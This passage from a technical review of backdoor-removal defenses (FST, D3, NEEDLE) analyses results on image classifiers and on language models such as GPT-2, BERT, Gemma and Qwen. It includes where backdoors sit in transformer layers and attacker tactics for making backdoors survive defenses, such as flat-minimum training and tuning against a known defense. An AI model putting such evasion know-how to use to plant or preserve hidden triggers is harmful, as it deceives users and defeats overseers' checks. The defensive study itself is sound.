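Min and colleagues had also tested FST at 10% poisoning, and reported a final ASR of 0.01% for BadNets and 0.34% for Blended on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate therefore can't explain the gap. A shortage of clean data can't explain it either, because the defender in the later test had more than twice as much.

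The trigger may explain part of it. Iwahana and colleagues used a picture of a sunflower for BadNets, whereas Min and colleagues used a checkerboard. A sunflower was also the trigger for Trojan, the other attack that FST handled worst. The sunflower BadNets backdoor was unusually hard to remove. Fine-Pruning, the method of Liu and colleagues that removes neurons inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes, also left its attack success rate at 100% on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced the rate to 2.78%, and Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), which trains against simulated triggers, reduced it to 1.29%.

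The comparison may favor Iwahana and colleagues' defense, because they chose its settings separately for each dataset but took FST's α from the original experiments. A larger α might have removed more of the backdoor. The result is still fair guidance for someone planning to use FST, because a defender without triggered images couldn't see that the ASR was still 100% and would have no obvious reason to raise α.

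A second test gave a much better figure. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how the source of the clean tuning data affects several defenses. The tests used a network closely related to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again with 10% poisoning and a 5% tuning set. After FST was applied against BadNets, the ASR was 0.23% and clean accuracy was 86.53%.

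The two BadNets results seem to conflict because they come from backdoors of very different difficulty. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, plain fine-tuning already cut the ASR to 1.90% and kept accuracy at 88.72%. FST removed slightly more of the backdoor but lost two more points of accuracy, so the test provides little evidence of whether its penalty helps. FST failed on the harder sunflower backdoor. FST's success therefore depends more on the particular backdoor than the original averages suggest.

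The source of the tuning data changed accuracy far more than it changed the ASR. When Wei and colleagues replaced the held-out CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet images, FST left an ASR of only 0.29%, but accuracy fell to about 77.6%. They then adjusted each ImageNet image slightly so that the poisoned model classified it correctly with more confidence. This raised accuracy after FST to 84.35%, but it also raised the ASR to 1.02%. The adjustment raised the ASR for all four sources of tuning data they tried, though never by more than one percentage point.

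### Does moving the features remove the backdoor?

Min and colleagues say FST works because the penalty moves the features, which separates triggered images from clean images of the target class. The experiments that changed only α are good evidence that the penalty is what removes the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but they don't show whether it does so by moving the features.

Min and colleagues rely on t-SNE plots for this. Before FST, triggered images from the Blended and Adaptive-Blend attacks were mixed with the target class in the plots, and afterward they were separate. But a network that has lost its backdoor assigns triggered images to their correct classes, so its last-layer features must let the output layer distinguish them from target-class images. Plots of a repaired network are therefore likely to show some separation whatever caused the repair.

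The penalty could also break a backdoor without changing any features. In the earlier example with three features, one feature appeared only in triggered images, with value 3, and the other two contributed −2 to the score. The reset removed that backdoor by replacing the trigger feature's weight of 1 with 0.1. If the reset had drawn 0.8 instead, the score would have been 0.4 and the backdoor would have survived, since clean training never changes that weight. FST's penalty keeps subtracting from it. With α = 0.2 and a step size of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.1 per step, ignoring the rescaling, and reaches 0.5 after three steps. The score is then −0.5, so the backdoor no longer works, even though the extractor still responds to the trigger as before.

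This would explain why FST was much more consistent than FT-init on CIFAR-10, because the reset randomizes the trigger's weight while the penalty steadily reverses it. It would also mean that the trigger's features might survive FST, and a little retraining could reconnect them to the target label. The explanation fits best when the trigger has features of its own. When triggered and clean images share most of their features, changing the output weights raises the clean loss, so the features themselves probably have to change.

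Moving the features is not enough by itself to remove a backdoor. On GTSRB, Iwahana and colleagues found that FST cut the BadNets model's clean accuracy from 95.08% to 89.49%, so it clearly changed the network, yet the model still assigned the target label to every triggered image. There is weak evidence from tuning data that moving further from the poisoned model does help. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images help to remove backdoors because they push the weights further away, and the ASR after FST rose slightly when they made the images more familiar.

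A direct test would freeze the feature extractor, reset the output layer and train only that layer with FST's penalty. If the ASR fell as far as it does under full FST, feature movement could not be the cause of the drop. If the ASR stayed high, the case for feature movement would be much stronger. Min and colleagues tested a frozen extractor only without the reset or the penalty, so their comparisons don't settle the question.

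## Maximizing distance from the poisoned weights

FST pushes the output weights away from their original values because Min and colleagues treat those weights as a stand-in for features. Wei and colleagues arrived at a similar penalty by measuring how clean loss and backdoor loss change as a network moves away from its poisoned weights. They based Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) on the results.

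### Continuing past the fine-tuned weights

Let θ now stand for every weight in the network, including the output layer. Plain fine-tuning moves the network from its poisoned weights θ_init to new weights θ_ft. Wei and colleagues examined the networks on the straight line through these two points:

θ_t = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init)

The line starts at the poisoned model at t = 0 and reaches the fine-tuned model at t = 1. At t = 2, every weight has moved twice as far as fine-tuning moved it, so a weight that went from 0.50 to 0.56 would be 0.62. The experimenters get the networks beyond t = 1 by extending the line, without further training, and measure their losses.

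They did this with PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of ResNet-18, and four backdoors: BadNets, WaNet, SSBA and the input-aware attack. They fine-tuned on all available clean images so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. For every attack except BadNets, clean loss fell steadily from t = 0 to t = 1 while backdoor loss stayed low and flat. Beyond t = 1, backdoor loss rose substantially and ASR dropped, with little increase in clean loss. This suggests that fine-tuning moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

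The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with the main results of Wei and colleagues, where plain fine-tuning on only 5% of the training data cut the ASR of the input-aware attack from 98.26% to 1.72% and that of WaNet from 89.73% to 17.10%. Presumably the fine-tuning settings differed, since extra clean data should not make fine-tuning weaker. The experiment also tests only one direction, the one in which clean training moved the weights. Going further that way weakened these backdoors, but moving the same distance in another direction might not.

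### Why backdoor loss might rise with distance

Wei and colleagues explain the rise with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. They assume that the poisoned weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss L_bd. The slope is then zero, and only the curvature term remains:

L_bd(θ_t) − L_bd(θ_init) ≈ (t²/2) vᵀHv, where v = θ_ft − θ_init

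H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_bd at θ_init, and vᵀHv measures how sharply the loss curves along v. At a minimum the loss cannot curve downward in any direction, so vᵀHv is never negative (H is positive semidefinite). Wei and colleagues conclude that backdoor loss grows roughly with the square of t.

That conclusion fails if vᵀHv is zero, which a positive semidefinite Hessian allows. For example, if a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a², then starting from the minimum at a = 0, b = 0, b can change by any amount without changing the loss. Moving away from the poisoned weights therefore helps only if part of the movement is in a direction where the backdoor loss curves upward, and a defender without triggered images cannot tell which directions those are.

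The assumption that the poisoned weights minimize the backdoor loss is also doubtful. The attacker trained on clean and poisoned images together, so the weights should roughly minimize the combined loss, but not necessarily the backdoor loss alone.

Quadratic growth also does not fit the measured curves very well. If backdoor loss had risen by 0.05 at t = 1, quadratic growth would raise it by 0.2 at t = 2. A network with a loss of 0.2 on a triggered image still gives the target label a probability of about 82%, so the attack would still succeed. The measured curves stay flat and then rise by a large amount, which suggests that the loss grew faster than the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues offer the argument only as a conceptual aid and leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

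### The D3 objective

In its simplest form, D3 looks for the weights furthest from the poisoned ones that still classify clean images well:

maximize d(θ, θ_init), subject to L_cl(θ) ≤ ε

Here d is a measure of distance, L_cl is the clean loss on the tuning set, and ε is the highest clean loss the defender will accept. Wei and colleagues made three changes to this formulation before using it.

To limit overfitting, the first change in D3 is to measure distance only on selected weights, by default those of the linear layers. Plain fine-tuning stays close to the poisoned weights and so keeps most of what the network learned from 50,000 images. If every weight moves as far as it can, the network may fit only the 2,500 images in the tuning set. PreAct-ResNet18 has one linear layer, the output layer, so the selected weights are the same w that FST penalizes. The other weights still train, but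 only on the clean loss.

Rescaling can also satisfy the objective without removing the backdoor. Doubling all the output weights, for example, moves w by its entire length but doesn't change which class scores highest. D3 therefore fixes the length of w, as FST does.

Finally, keeping the clean loss strictly under ε at every step would be expensive, so D3 replaces the limit with a penalty:

minimize −‖w − w_ori‖ + λ max(0, L_cl(θ) − ε), subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖

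The second term is a hinge penalty, which is zero when the clean loss is at or below ε and rises in proportion to the excess above it. With the default values in Wei and colleagues' appendix, λ = 10 and ε = 0.1, a clean loss of 0.3 adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the objective, while a clean loss of 0.05 adds nothing. The distance term alone determines the weight updates until the clean loss exceeds ε. The gradient of the clean loss, multiplied by 10, then also pushes the weights back toward lower clean loss.

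For each batch of clean images, the defender computes the objective, takes one gradient step on all the weights and rescales w to its original length. This takes only slightly longer than plain fine-tuning. The algorithm starts at the poisoned weights, where the distance is zero and its gradient is undefined, so something other than the distance term has to move w first. A batch with a clean loss above ε would be enough.

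Limiting the mean clean loss to 0.1 guarantees only about 86% accuracy, and only on the tuning set. If the network misclassifies an image, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Wei and colleagues write that a clean loss below ε implies an accuracy above e^(−ε), which is 90.5% for ε = 0.1, but this is a bound on the average probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

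### How D3 relates to Feature Shift Tuning

Wei and colleagues call FST a special case of D3. To get from one to the other, they set ε to zero, select the output layer and replace the distance with the negative inner product of the new and original weights. The last replacement matters less than it appears to. Although they don't show this, the ordinary distance already favors the same weights once the length is fixed. If w and w_ori both have length C, expanding the square gives

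‖w − w_ori‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖w_ori‖² − 2⟨w, w_ori⟩ = 2C² − 2⟨w, w_ori⟩

Since 2C² is constant, the distance grows exactly when the inner product shrinks. In the earlier FST example, w = (4, 3) and w_ori = (3, 4) both had length 5, and their inner product was 24. The formula gives a squared distance of 50 − 48 = 2, which matches the direct calculation, 1² + (−1)² = 2. Either penalty alone would drive w to −w_ori, at a distance of 2C.

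FST and D3 both rescale w after each step, so only the part of the push that turns w has a lasting effect. The size of this part depends on the angle φ between w and w_ori. For FST, it is αC sin φ, which is zero when w points along w_ori and largest when the two are at right angles. For D3, it is cos(φ/2), which is close to 1 just after w leaves w_ori and falls to zero as w approaches −w_ori.

This helps explain why the two methods can start from different weights. FST starts with random output weights, and without that reset its penalty would barely turn the weights at first. D3 starts with the poisoned output weights, and its push is strongest as soon as w moves away from them.

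FST keeps minimizing the clean loss throughout, whereas D3 stops minimizing it once it reaches ε. D3 also applies to all linear layers by default, while the original FST covers only the last one.

### Why distance alone cannot guarantee removal

A network can move a long way and still compute exactly the same function. Suppose its last hidden layer has two neurons. The first responds to an ordinary image feature and the second to the trigger, and the score for the target label is

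−2h₁ + 3h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are the neurons' outputs. Now swap the two neurons, so that the first responds to the trigger and the second to the ordinary feature, and swap their output weights to match. Every input gets the same score as before, so clean accuracy and the backdoor are both unchanged. But the output weights have moved from (−2, 3) to (3, −2), a distance of about 7.07. The vector has length 3.61, so the largest distance that D3's length constraint allows is 7.21. The swap achieves 98% of it and removes nothing. FST's penalty would reward the swap just as much, since it lowers the inner product from 13 to −12, close to the minimum of −13.

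This counterexample rests on permutation invariance, a well-known property of neural networks, and is not in the D3 paper. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, state the property for networks with any number of layers. If P_l is a matrix that reorders the neurons of layer l, then replacing each layer's weights W_l with P_l W_l P_{l−1}ᵀ leaves the output the same for every input, provided the input and final output keep their order. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that permuting hidden units hid backdoors from methods that compare weights but not from two methods that examine outputs or activations.

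In a full-sized output layer, randomly reordering the 512 features would usually leave the new weights nearly perpendicular to the old ones, provided the weights for each class average about zero. The distance between them would then be about 1.41C, or 71% of the maximum.

Gradient descent is unlikely to arrive at an exact reordering, because the networks in between would probably misclassify many clean images, and the hinge penalty would keep training away from them. Still, the example shows that a large distance, a low clean loss and a fixed length together do not rule out a backdoor. Peng and colleagues use clean data to train a path of networks between a poisoned model and a reordered copy of it. The backdoor works at both ends of the path, and the loss on triggered images rises in between.

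Other work suggests that a defender may not need to reward distance at all. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, retrained only the output layer and penalized departure from its original weights:

(η/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ,ori)²

where η sets the strength of the penalty and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the network's predictions depend on weight i. They used natural gradient descent, an optimizer that takes account of how each change in the weights affects the predictions. On CIFAR-10, ordinary gradient descent on the output layer left the ASR of Blended at 97.29%. Their method lowered it to 0.38%, with clean accuracy falling from 94.11% to 91.17%.

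This suggests that the direction in which the weights move matters at least as much as how far they move. However, weights that hardly affect the predictions could still have moved far, because the penalty on them is weak. The method also removed backdoors less reliably in Min and colleagues' comparison.

### Results at 10% poisoning

Wei and colleagues tested D3 on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, giving the defender 5% of the training data. One attack, LF, uses a trigger smoothed by filtering out its fine detail. The table compares D3 with plain fine-tuning and with Zhu and colleagues' sharpness-aware fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

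| Attack | ASR before | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, sharpness-aware | ASR, D3 | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 | 1.48 | 2.28 | 0.74 | 91.32 | 90.77 |
| Blended | 99.92 | 96.11 | 11.61 | 0.22 | 93.47 | 92.29 |
| WaNet | 89.73 | 17.10 | 1.31 | 0.04 | 91.25 | 93.31 |
| LF | 99.28 | 78.44 | 6.89 | 1.31 | 93.19 | 92.37 |
| Input-aware | 98.26 | 1.72 | 1.54 | 0.06 | 90.67 | 92.96 |
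| SIG | 98.27 | 2.37 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 84.48 | 89.99 |
| SSBA | 97.86 | 74.79 | 3.20 | 0.81 | 92.88 | 91.85 |
| Average | 96.91 | 38.86 | 3.91 | 0.46 | 91.04 | 91.93 |

D3 helped most against Blended, LF and SSBA, the backdoors that plain fine-tuning mostly failed to remove. The closest competing defense was Shared Adversarial Unlearning, which reduced average ASR to 1.04%, but its clean accuracy was about two points lower than D3's.

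The rise in average accuracy is misleading. Wei and colleagues took most of their poisoned models from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of attacks and defenses. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that the benchmark trains its WaNet and input-aware models for 100 epochs on a schedule that first lowers the learning rate at epoch 100, so the rate never drops and the models finish undertrained. Fine-tuning then continues their training and raises their accuracy. To test this, Xu and colleagues applied plain fine-tuning and two related defenses to a WaNet-style model with almost no poisoned images, and accuracy rose by 1.84 points on average. When they changed only the schedule, the same defenses lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

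Xu and colleagues' finding probably explains why D3 raised accuracy by more than two points on these two attacks. The 5.5-point gain on SIG may have another cause. At 10% poisoning, every CIFAR-10 training image of the target class carries the SIG signal, so the network is not trained on any clean images of that class until the defender supplies some. On the other four attacks, D3 reduced accuracy by an average of 0.9 points, which is a better estimate of how much the defense harms accuracy. The Defense Effectiveness Rating does not reflect the gains because it counts any increase in accuracy as zero.

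Wei and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for BadNets, Blended and LF. At 1%, where plain fine-tuning had mostly failed in Min and colleagues' experiments, the ASR after D3 was 0.68% for BadNets, 0.24% for Blended and 1.28% for LF. At 50%, the ASR did not exceed 2.10% for any of the three. D3 also lowered the ASR of Adaptive-Blend at 1% poisoning from 67.11% to 1.24%.

In their appendix, Wei and colleagues report similar results on other networks and datasets, though D3 was weaker in a few cases. On GTSRB, D3 cut the average ASR from 90.89% to 0.10% and lowered accuracy by half a point. On VGG19, it cut the average ASR from 84.69% to 2.98%, but 6.25% of Blended attacks still worked. For Tiny-ImageNet, they used a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, doubled the tuning set to 10% and chose new values for λ and ε. Blended attacks still succeeded 4.48% of the time, and D3 lowered accuracy by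 about two to three points on each attack. They also ran a small test on text with HiddenKiller, an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure. D3 cut its ASR from 88.93% to 1.35% on movie reviews and from 96.68% to 1.23% on news articles.

D3 and FST both push the output layer toward the point opposite the poisoned weights, so the sunflower backdoor that FST failed to remove would be a useful test for D3.

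### Choosing the settings

The multiplier λ controls the tradeoff between clean accuracy and backdoor removal in D3. Wei and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with ε fixed at 0.1. The accuracy column shows the average across the three attacks, and all figures are percentages.

| λ | BadNets ASR | Blended ASR | WaNet ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 90.02 |
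| 10 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 92.12 |
| 20 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.09 | 92.40 |
| 30 | 2.03 | 4.28 | 0.49 | 92.42 |
| 40 | 2.01 | 23.36 | 2.84 | 92.49 |

Raising λ from 10 to 40 improved average accuracy by only 0.37 points but brought the Blended attack's success rate back up to 23.36%. A defender without triggered images would see only the accuracy gain, so choosing λ by clean accuracy alone would favor the less secure setting. The appendix recommends values from 10 to 100 for difficult tasks with weaker models. On CIFAR-10, Blended had already partly recovered at 40, though the right value may well differ for harder data.

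The threshold ε mattered much less. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 lowered the average ASR from 0.84% to 0.18% and accuracy from 92.29% to 91.88%. At ε = 0 the hinge term is always active, because the clean loss is always positive, so D3 becomes ordinary fine-tuning plus a reward for distance. That version still worked, so D3 does not need a positive threshold to be effective.

With a tuning set of 500 images, 1% of the training data, ASR stayed below 3% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Accuracy was affected more, and for BadNets it was 2.2 points lower than with 2,500 images. Replacing the real images with 2,500 synthetic ones from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, changed little. The highest ASR with synthetic images was 1.11%, and accuracy stayed within half a point of that with real images.

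Wei and colleagues also measured distance on one layer at a time, testing ten layers of PreAct-ResNet18. D3 countered the backdoors whichever layer they chose. Accuracy held up best when they used one of the last three layers and worst when they used a middle one, perhaps because the middle layers extract features needed to classify clean images. These tests don't show where the backdoors were stored, because the whole network kept training in every case and could have changed in other layers.

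### Backdoors trained into flat minima

An attacker who expects D3 can try to make the backdoor survive a long move. Wei and colleagues simulated this by training the poisoned model with sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, this method finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss sharply and trains the network to keep its loss low even there. The result is a flat minimum, a wide area in which both clean and triggered images keep a low loss. In the Taylor argument, flatness makes vᵀHv smaller, so the defender has to move further for the same rise in backdoor loss. (Zhu and colleagues use the same technique as a defense, but they apply it to clean images alone.)

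The attacker's budget sets the size of the weight changes that the backdoor must withstand during training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, after each defense on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Budget | No defense | Plain fine-tuning | Sharpness-aware | FST | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 | 96.43 | 26.30 | 17.74 | 1.43 | 0.76 |
| BadNets | 2 | 96.28 | 33.01 | 36.34 | 2.76 | 0.72 |
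| BadNets | 3 | 95.60 | 71.24 | 54.79 | 4.01 | 1.24 |
| Blended | 1 | 99.73 | 71.80 | 72.71 | 3.56 | 0.14 |
| Blended | 2 | 99.37 | 83.42 | 82.80 | 6.85 | 1.22 |
| Blended | 3 | 99.78 | 82.17 | 91.93 | 12.64 | 2.74 |

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning had reduced the ordinary Blended backdoor's attack success rate to 11.61%, but left the flattest version at 91.93%. D3 kept every backdoor below 3%. FST was the only other method that remained effective, and its clean accuracy was within a percentage point of D3's in every test. The success of both methods is good evidence for the penalty they share. The test can't show why D3 did better, since the methods differ in their starting points, how they push the weights away, and how they treat clean loss.

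Flatness clearly strengthened the BadNets backdoor against plain fine-tuning, which had reduced the ordinary version to 1.48%. It did not strengthen the Blended backdoor, where plain fine-tuning left the ordinary version at 96.11%, higher than any of the three flattened versions.

The attack is also less targeted than it could be. Sharpness-aware minimization protects the backdoor against small weight changes in general, but D3 makes a large change to the output layer in a direction the attacker can predict. The attacker knows w_ori and, with control over training, could run D3 on copies of the model and adjust the backdoor until it survived. The flat-minimum test gives little evidence of how well D3 would work against such an attack.

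## Where in a network the backdoor sits

A reset removes a backdoor only if it changes weights that the backdoor depends on. FST, for example, failed on VGG19 when its penalty covered only the last of several linear layers. A defender who knew where backdoors usually sit could reset only those layers. Most of the research on this question concerns language models, and the answers conflict, partly because researchers ran different kinds of tests.

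The language models here are transformers. Their first layer, the word embeddings, turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. Each later layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP module, a small network that processes each position separately. Each module adds its output to the vector at each position.

### What different tests can prove

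The most direct way to locate a backdoor is to swap parts between a poisoned network and a clean one. If replacing the poisoned network's word embeddings with the clean network's removes the backdoor, the backdoor depended on changes to those embeddings. The swapped parts must be compatible, which is realistic when the attacker fine-tuned a public model that is still available. Swapping layers between separately trained networks usually doesn't work.

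Researchers can also disable part of the network, or replace it with something simpler, and measure the ASR again. A large drop shows that the backdoor depends on that part, but the network may depend on it for everything else too. The drop also doesn't show that the attacker changed that part.

The remaining approach uses activations, the vectors that pass through the network. The researcher averages them over prompts with the trigger and over prompts without it, then subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. If erasing this direction from the activations stops the backdoor, the trigger acts through it, though the weights that detect the trigger may be in an earlier layer.

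Suppose an attacker uses the rare word "cf" as a trigger and changes only the MLP in layer 5, so that it pushes the network toward the target label when it receives the word's original vector. Replacing layer 5 with a clean copy removes the backdoor, but replacing the word embeddings with clean ones does not. Setting the vector for "cf" to zero also removes the backdoor, because layer 5 no longer receives the trigger. A disabling test would therefore locate the backdoor in the word embeddings, which the attacker never changed. An activation test might find a clear direction in layer 20, even though that layer only passes on what layer 5 computed.

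### Early MLP modules in GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer text generator, on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a three-word trigger phrase and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. They then replaced the output of one module at a time with its average on text without the trigger. The table shows the ASR, which in this study is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gave the model's responses to triggered prompts. When no output was replaced, the ASR was 0.29.

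| Layer | Attention disabled | MLP disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Disabling either module in layer 1 made the text incoherent, so those two results are weak evidence about the backdoor. Among the other modules, the MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 mattered most, and no module after layer 8 had a significant effect. Disabling the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the ASR to 0.12, barely below the ASR with only the layer 3 MLP disabled.

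Lamparth and Reuel concluded that early MLPs, in combination with the word embeddings, matter most to the backdoor. The evidence for the embeddings is weaker. They took an unpoisoned GPT-2 and replaced two early MLPs with simple linear maps designed to imitate a backdoor. This raised the attack success rate from 0.00 to 0.03, or to 0.06 when they also mixed part of a curse word's vector into the vectors of the trigger phrase.

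Earlier experiments used tiny three-layer models trained on lists of positive and negative words, where a trigger word switches the output from positive to negative. Disabling any one of the three MLPs removed the backdoor completely. But converting each module's output directly into word scores showed that the second MLP favored only positive words. The backdoor therefore depended on the second MLP even though that module did not itself push the output toward negative words.

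Another experiment makes it harder to tie the backdoor to particular layers. Lamparth and Reuel froze one MLP of GPT-2 Medium while they trained the backdoor into it. Freezing the MLP in layer 16 or 22 held the attack success rate to 0.12, slightly lower than the 0.14 from freezing the one in layer 2, even though disabling such late layers in the finished model had little effect. They point out that freezing a module changes how training can reach its goal, so the backdoor may form elsewhere. They call their results "not necessary and sufficient" and say that stronger backdoors and larger models still need testing.

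### Word embeddings or later layers in BERT

Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, trace the backdoor to the word embeddings instead. They mainly trained BERT, an older language model, to classify text, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Their defense trains only the word embeddings on the suspicious data and flags the tokens whose vectors change most. It then overwrites the most changed entries of those vectors with values from the padding token, a filler that carries no meaning, and briefly fine-tunes the model on clean data. On movie reviews, this lowered the ASR from 100% to 5.97% for a rare-word trigger and to 5.50% for the trigger sentence "I watched a 3D movie".

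To test whether other layers mattered as much as the word embeddings, the researchers took BERT's first five layers one at a time and zeroed every weight that had changed more than that layer's average. They concluded that changes outside the word embeddings were not strongly linked to the backdoor. But with the rare-word trigger, these edits cut accuracy from 91% to between 51% and 68%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. The attack success rate ended up anywhere from 23% to 91%. Zeroing a weight also erases what BERT learned before the attack, so the test mostly shows that the edits broke the model.

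A better test in the same paper is evidence against the backdoor sitting in the embeddings. When Jiang and colleagues reset the flagged tokens' embeddings to their original pretrained BERT values, the trigger sentence still worked 99.88% of the time. When they used the padding token's values instead, it worked only 4.91% of the time. The later layers could evidently recognize the sentence from ordinary word vectors, as layer 5 does in the example above, but not from the padding values. For a trigger based on sentence structure, restoring the pretrained values lowered the ASR from 86.89% to 43.56%. The comparison did not include the rare-word trigger.

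Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Apple of Sodom*, swapped parts between a poisoned model and a clean one. Their attack, BadCSE, targets models that summarize a whole sentence as one vector. One version trains BERT to give a triggered sentence the negative of its usual vector. They built one hybrid with the poisoned word embeddings and the clean encoder (everything after the word embeddings), and another with the clean word embeddings and the poisoned encoder. On 200 triggered sentences, the hybrid with the poisoned encoder gave vectors similar to the fully poisoned model's, and the other gave vectors similar to the clean model's, which places the backdoor in the encoder. The evidence is a t-SNE plot with no ASR for either hybrid, but the plot separates the two groups clearly, which is enough for this comparison.

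Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the tests used. Both BERT studies restored clean word embeddings, and in each a backdoor kept working. Chen and colleagues count early MLPs as part of the encoder, so their result is compatible with the GPT-2 result.

Differences between attacks may explain the rest. An attacker's training can change a rare word's vector without affecting ordinary text, whereas clean examples help keep the vector of a common word such as "watched" from changing. Rare-word triggers might therefore rely more on the embeddings. But BadCSE also used a rare word, "cf", and its backdoor was still in the encoder. None of these studies ran the same test on all the attacks, so the question remains open.

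An attacker who controls training can also choose where the backdoor sits. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier attack that plants backdoors in intermediate layers so that they last longer. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found signs of backdoors mainly in deeper layers and another that suppressed a backdoor by disabling about 3% of the attention heads, the units that make up attention modules.

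### A backdoor as a direction in the activations

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method that finds one backdoor direction in each layer rather than singling out a layer. It then edits the weights so that each layer can no longer produce output along that direction. The editing requires no training, clean copy of the model or poisoned data, but the defender must already know the trigger.

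To find the direction, the defender runs the model on 100 prompts with and without the trigger, averages the activations over the tokens of the responses and takes the difference. NEEDLE then removes the part of this difference that lies along the average activation on ordinary prompts, and scales the rest to length 1. Call the result b. If W is the matrix that produces a module's output, the simplest edit is

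W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

which leaves bᵀW′ = 0, so the module's output no longer has any component along b.

Used alone, this edit made the models less safe. In a Gemma model with a backdoor that produced insults, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5.5%, but the rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse such requests, so erasing the backdoor direction weakened those too.

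NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which it finds by comparing refused and answered requests. With these as the columns of a matrix R, let u = b − RRᵀb, the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. The edit becomes

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

This still gives bᵀW′ = 0, but RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the weights write along the refusal directions exactly as before.

In a two-dimensional example, let b = (0.6, 0.8), let the only refusal direction be (1, 0), and let one column of W be (2, 1). The column's component along b is 2. The simple edit turns the column into (0.8, −0.6), which removes that component but also cuts the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. The protected edit uses u = (0, 0.8) and turns the column into (2, −1.5), which also has no component along b but keeps the refusal component at 2. However, it changes the weights more, by a length of 2.5 instead of 2, and this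 change grows as b gets closer to the refusal directions.

NEEDLE applies the edit to layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the inputs to later layers, so NEEDLE also adjusts each layer's MLP slightly to keep the refusal components near their original values.

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on two models with about 4 billion parameters, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They planted three behaviors (an insult, a fixed refusal, and a fake secret key in generated code), each triggered by either the word "BadMagic" or a sentence stating the current year. The table compares NEEDLE with overwrite fine-tuning, which also uses the trigger, inserting it into 100 ordinary prompts and training the model to answer them normally. All figures are attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

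| Behavior | Trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, overwrite | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Word | 3.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Insult | Year | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | Word | 0.00 | 0.50 | 11.50 | 0.50 |
| Refusal | Year | 6.50 | 0.50 | 15.50 | 0.50 |
| Secret key | Word | 0.00 | 84.00 | 0.00 | 85.50 |
| Secret key | Year | 0.00 | 91.50 | 0.00 | 90.00 |

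NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR in the study, 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen, compared with over 99% on both models before the edit. Its advantage over overwrite fine-tuning comes entirely from the secret-key attacks. The comparison there was uneven because the secret-key backdoor responds only to coding requests. NEEDLE used coding prompts to find its direction, while overwrite fine-tuning used the same general instructions as for the other attacks.

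NEEDLE disturbed the models less. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and following instructions fell by an average of 0.48% on Gemma and 0.72% on Qwen, relative to the scores before the edit. Harmful responses rose by 3.95 points on Gemma. On Qwen they fell by 3.74 points on average, but only because they fell by 28.5 points for one attack, while for the other five they rose by an average of about 1.2. In smaller tests with the insult backdoor, NEEDLE also cut the ASR from 100% to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and to 5% or less on two models that the researchers had poisoned by training all the weights.

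The overlap with refusal varies a lot by attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the backdoor direction lies entirely within the four refusal directions, the overlap averaged 0.40 on Gemma and 0.59 on Qwen for insults, but 0.19 and 0.17 for secret keys. For the refusal backdoor it was 0.62 and 0.86, as expected, since the attacker's output is itself a refusal. NEEDLE also did worst on that backdoor.

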